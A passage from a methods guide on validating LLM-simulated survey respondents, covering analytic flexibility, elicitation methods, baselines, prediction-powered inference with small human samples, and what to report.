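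Huang and Lee later tested the list of fields and the formal wording separately. The list moved Claude's shares 0.090 steps closer to the human shares, while the formal wording moved them 0.137 steps away, so the list was worth keeping without the wording. These results come from two questions and one unweighted sample, which is too little to show how often the two targets conflict.

The researcher also has to decide in advance how large an error is acceptable. Researchers often mistake a non-significant difference between simulated and human shares for a match, but a test on a small human sample can miss a large difference. Hou and Wang recommend an equivalence test, which the simulation passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

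Suppose the tolerance for the share choosing A in the tap-water survey is five points. With 100 human respondents, the usual 90 per cent interval extends about eight points either way, so no simulation could pass. The test would need about 270 human respondents even if the simulated share exactly matched the share in the human sample.

### How a free choice of settings can produce a wanted result

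A simulated survey involves many defensible choices, and rerunning it costs very little. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much those choices can change a finding. The human data came from 85 people who answered two questionnaires, one on the belief that people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Cummins simulated these people with 252 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, amount of personal detail, and number of questions per prompt.

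Among the 85 people, the two scores had a correlation of 0.26. In the simulations, it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so somebody could have chosen settings to get a strong link, no link or a reversed one. Even small changes in settings could alter the result. With one set-up of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correlation was 0.24 at a temperature of 1, zero at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

Some of this spread comes from the small sample. When Cummins split the 85 people into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, and the typical simulation was off by about the same amount, 0.26. But randomness in the models' answers doesn't explain the range, because the combinations with a temperature of 0 spanned all of it.

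Cummins then repeated a test from the original silicon-sample study by Argyle and colleagues. The test compares how strongly pairs of characteristics, such as ideology and church attendance, are associated among simulated people and among real ones. In the original study, the simulated associations correlated at 0.72 with the human ones. Cummins tried 66 combinations of settings on 500 of the respondents, and the 53 that produced enough answers to analyse gave correlations from 0.23 to 0.84. GPT-3.5 Turbo with full personal details and a temperature of 1.5 gave the highest correlation, but the same settings had been among the weaker ones for the two questionnaires, so settings that worked in one published study are a poor guide to the next.

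The remedy is to divide the human respondents at random, choose the settings using one part and report the result on the other. For the two questionnaires, the settings Cummins chose this way produced a correlation that differed from the human one by 0.003 in the first half and 0.381 in the second. The close match in the first half was luck, which is likely with 252 attempts and about 42 people. In the larger survey, the chosen settings did much better, scoring 0.88 in the first half and 0.80 in the second.

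Researchers can also run all the settings they consider reasonable and publish the full range of results, which psychologists call a specification curve. Crainic, Yee and Koh adapt this method to prompts in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* and calculate how much of the variation in the answers each choice explains. Registering the list of settings before the first run stops researchers from quietly dropping those that give inconvenient results.

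### What a second method can reveal

Using a second method to elicit answers can reveal a lot when a question lets people tick every option that applies. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) put such questions to simulated panels of up to 500 people, each described by four demographic attributes. Every simulated person answered twice, once by listing the options that applied and once by giving each option a probability from 0 to 100. Doudkin works for Minds AI Labs, Inc., and discloses a commercial interest in simulated panels, though the main findings count against the way such panels are usually validated.

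The main results cover an American question about media use, an American question about recent life events, and a German question about important issues that allowed at most two choices. Between three and five models answered each question, giving 128 combinations of a model and an option. In 66 of them, no simulated person ticked the option. In two of the five models' panels, nobody had visited an emergency room, although 22 per cent of real respondents had. In two of the three German panels, nobody named immigration, although 23 per cent of real Germans did.

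With probabilities, none of the 128 was empty. This is almost guaranteed because any probability above zero counts, so the error is a more useful measure. On the two questions without a limit, probabilities brought the simulated percentages closer to the human ones in all eight comparisons, by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points per option on average.

On the German question, two models did worse with probabilities than with lists, by 10.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 20.5 for GPT-4o mini. Respondents could choose at most two issues, so the probabilities should have added up to no more than 200 per cent, but these models' averages added up to 620 and 760 per cent. When Doudkin scaled them down to a permitted total, both models did better with probabilities than with lists, by 12.8 and 9.8 points. Doudkin chose this correction after seeing the problem, so it needs a new test. Still, adding up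 the probabilities is a quick check for any question that limits how many answers people can choose.

Researchers can spot answer options that nobody chose and impossible totals without any human data. But when two methods give different, plausible shares, researchers need human answers to tell which is closer. Running a second model is also worthwhile because results can differ between models. In Huang and Lee's simulations using GPT-5.4-mini, all respondents agreed that vaccines are safe, while 34 per cent disagreed in those using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among the real respondents, 70 per cent agreed and 4 per cent disagreed.

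### Turning probabilities into answers

In September and October 2026, several companies released models that return a probability for each point on a scale instead of text, which rules out refusals and unreadable replies. *Probable but Not Valid* tests 14 of these "decision models" on a 68-question workplace survey, using the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees, and compares them with 47 models that write text.

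To create a file of simulated people, a researcher must turn each set of probabilities into one answer. The researcher can draw at random from the probabilities, take the most likely option, or round the average. If the answers A to D count as 1 to 4, the human shares in the tap-water survey average 1.9, which rounds to 2. If a model gave everyone in the town those shares as probabilities, rounding would therefore assign answer B to everyone.

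In the audit, drawing answers at random brought the answer shares of all fourteen models closer to the human ones. Random drawing also weakened the correlations between questions in every model, by more than half in seven of them, because each answer is drawn separately. On a combined score, the best decision model, Jev 1.13, would rank 5th among the 47 text-writing models if the researcher took its most likely options, and 27th if they rounded its averages. Most of that difference comes from the noisiest part of the score. The conversion rule is therefore one of the settings to choose before scoring.

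Some negatively worded statements in the survey provided another check. For "I usually resist new ideas", the real employees averaged 1.9 on the five-point scale and one decision model averaged 3.9, apparently because it had treated the statement as positive. Researchers can also use a question whose typical answer is known to detect whether their script has reversed a scale by mistake.

### Invalid answers and missing opinions

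A study should report how many answers it asked for as well as how many it analysed. In Cummins's repeat of the silicon-sample test, the number of simulated people with a full set of answers ranged from 0 to 500 out of 500, partly because some models refused to guess a person's gender, age or race. One set of results that could still be analysed included 6 simulated people. A study should also count refusals, unreadable replies and replies cut off by a length limit separately.

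Models can also underuse an answer that people often give. About a quarter of the respondents in Huang and Lee's study neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe, but the models predicted that answer for only 0 to 5 per cent of them. People sometimes choose a middle answer because they have no opinion, and a model that infers a view from each profile will miss them. Comparing how often people and models choose "neither" or "don't know" reveals this gap, which an average score can hide.

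### Baselines, and why matching totals proves little

The evidence for many simulated surveys is a close match with published percentages. Doudkin tested that argument by asking the same models directly, without personas, what percentage of the population would choose each option. The average error was 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 for the panels that listed options, and the direct question was more accurate in all nine comparisons. But panels that stated probabilities had an average error of 5.3 points once those probabilities respected the limit on choices, and they were more accurate than the direct question in four of the nine comparisons.

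Matching the totals isn't evidence that a model has simulated individuals if it can match them without simulating anyone. The model may have been trained on the published table, and the totals also stay the same if every answer is assigned to the wrong person, as in the shuffled baseline.

Errors can also cancel out. Hou and Wang's two equal groups have true percentages of 30 and 70, for a total of 50. Suppose a simulation draws 70 per cent of its people from the first group and estimates the two percentages at 40 and 80. Its total is 52 per cent, which looks close to the true figure. When the researcher corrects the mix of groups, the total rises to 60 per cent, because drawing too many people from the first group had largely offset the overestimates in both groups.

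Unpublished results make a harder test. Doudkin calculated the answers of three narrow demographic groups from the raw data of the life-events survey. Using the national percentages as the prediction for each group gave an average error of 7.0 points. The better of the two panel methods had an error of 7.7 points and the direct question 7.5, so neither was more accurate than assuming that each group matched the country as a whole. The difference is small and there were only three groups, but a check against national totals would not have revealed the problem.

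The right baseline depends on the claim:

- **For personas**, the baseline is the same model without them. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* covers more than 70,000 answers from American respondents and finds no clear overall gain from detailed personas in two models, and in many cases a loss.
- **For individuals**, it is a statistical model with the same profile information. Such a model had a significantly higher weighted kappa than the language models in four of Huang and Lee's six comparisons.
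- **For probability forecasts**, it is the answer shares of other people. All fourteen decision models predicted individuals worse than the shares of 163 other employees did, by 6 to 55 per cent.
- **For scores in general**, it is a second human sample of the same size. In the audit, another 100 real employees scored 0.79 on average against the first 100, and the best language model scored 0.84. With so few people, that score can't separate a good simulation from a real survey.

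The low scores for individuals are only partly due to the models. In the audit, a regression that used the profiles and the 163 other people's answers predicted just 1.0 per cent better than the shares of those people who gave each answer. The profiles contained little information about how anyone would answer, so no method could have predicted individuals well from them.

If the researcher plans to analyze several questions together, the simulated answers also need a check such as the self-correlation distance. *Answering the persona, not the person* estimates that real Europeans' answers to 15 attitude questions vary along nearly ten independent dimensions, while simulated Europeans' answers vary along about five. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compares people's whole sets of answers with one another, and all six models it covers fail this test on American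 respondents.

### Correcting the estimate with a small human sample

Simulating more people does not reduce a model's bias, but it makes the result look more certain. Hou and Wang calculate that when the true share is 45 per cent and the simulated share is 50, a nominal 95 per cent confidence interval contains the true share 81 per cent of the time with 100 simulated answers, but only 11 per cent of the time with 1,000.

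A small random sample of people can remove the bias from a particular estimate. The researcher asks $n$ people the question and has the model predict their answers too. The difference shows how far off the model is, and the researcher adds it to the model's average for a larger group of $M$ people whose profiles are known but who have not answered. If $y_i$ is a person's real answer, $f(x)$ the model's prediction for profile $x$, and $\lambda$ the weight given to the model, the corrected estimate is

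$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} f(x'_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - \lambda f(x_i)\big)$$

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose the model predicts that 15 per cent of the town distrusts its tap water. In a random sample of 100 people, 26 per cent distrust it, but the model predicts 16 per cent for the same people. With a weight of 1, the corrected estimate is 15 + (26 − 16) = 25 per cent. If the model is ten points too low for everyone, the correction adds the ten points back.

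The human sample removes the bias whether the model is good or bad. What a good model adds is precision. In an example by Hou and Wang with 100 respondents and 900 further profiles, the corrected estimate is as precise as a plain survey of 148 people. The numbers in that example imply a correlation of 0.6 between predicted and real answers. In general, if $r$ is that correlation and the weight is the best possible one, the human sample is worth

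$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \dfrac{r^2}{1+n/M}}$$

*Answering the persona, not the person* reports a correlation of 0.28 for Gemini. At that correlation, the same 100 people would be equivalent to only about 108. A model that predicts individuals poorly therefore saves very little fieldwork, even if its totals look right.

The weight given to the model's predictions also affects precision. If the predictions vary a lot but track the real answers badly, giving them full weight makes the estimate less precise than the human sample alone. Hou and Wang report that, for one question about diet, a tuned weight increased the effective size of the human sample by about 14 per cent, while a fixed weight of 1 reduced precision. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) tunes the weight separately for each question. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) compares several ways of using human answers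 and finds that saving them for the correction works better than using them for training, at least with the small samples it covers.

The guarantee requires a random sample from the population of interest, or a credible adjustment for who took part. The people used for the correction should not be the ones whose answers helped choose the prompt. The correction fixes only the estimate it was designed for. It leaves the simulated data unchanged, so a later analysis of another question or a subgroup would still contain the original errors.

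Doudkin tried a simpler correction on thirty more demographic groups. The stated probabilities ranked the groups fairly well on each option but were too high or too low overall. Subtracting the average error in ten of the groups reduced the error in the rest from 6.1 to 4.4 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 5.1 to 2.8 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The national table's error was 4.9 points. Doudkin designed this analysis after seeing the earlier results and didn't compare it with the regression methods that survey statisticians normally use for small groups.

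### Running the checks and reporting the settings

QSTN, the free software toolkit behind part of the eight-method comparison, automates much of the routine work. From one questionnaire and a list of personas, it can:

- ask the questions one at a time, in one continuing conversation or all together;
- reverse the options, change their labels, remove "don't know", or add and remove a middle category;
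- add typing errors, replace words with synonyms, or paraphrase the question;
- switch between token probabilities, constrained answers, stated percentages and free text;
- turn the replies into a table of answers.

In tests with these variations, reversing the options left 8 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers fully stable, compared with 50 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and 69 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Removing the refusal option reduced stability less in all three models.

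QSTN's *Response Generation & Parsing Tutorial (Without Inference)* shows that the default instruction for both constrained choice and token probabilities is to give "the most probable answer option". A researcher who wants the share for each option should replace that wording. The software marks unreadable replies and missing probabilities in an error column, so they are easy to count. When it reads token probabilities, it returns shares that already add up to one, so the researcher has to save the original probabilities to know how much of the total fell on the valid options.

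A report should give enough detail for somebody else to repeat the survey:

- the exact model version, the provider and the dates of the runs;
- the full prompts, including the question wording, the order of the options and any field names;
- the source of the personas, and how many different ones there were (Doudkin's panels of 500 contained only 57 to 120 distinct descriptions);
- the elicitation method, temperature, reasoning setting and number of runs;
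- the rules for reading answers, handling refusals and converting probabilities;
- every combination of settings tried, including those that the researcher rejected.

The dates of the runs matter because a commercial model can give different results under the same name. When Huang and Lee reran their basic prompt one to two months later, the distance between the model's shares and the human shares on vaccine safety fell by 0.085 steps for GPT-5.4-mini and rose by 0.044 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They can't tell whether the companies had changed the models or the results varied from run to run.

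Switching to a newer model calls for new checks. In the audit, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one in 8 of 10 product lines, and in 5 of them the drop was larger than sampling noise could explain. Researchers who always use the latest version in a long-running study could mistake such a change for a shift in public opinion. Running the old and new versions on the same questions before the old one is withdrawn would show how much of the change comes from the model.
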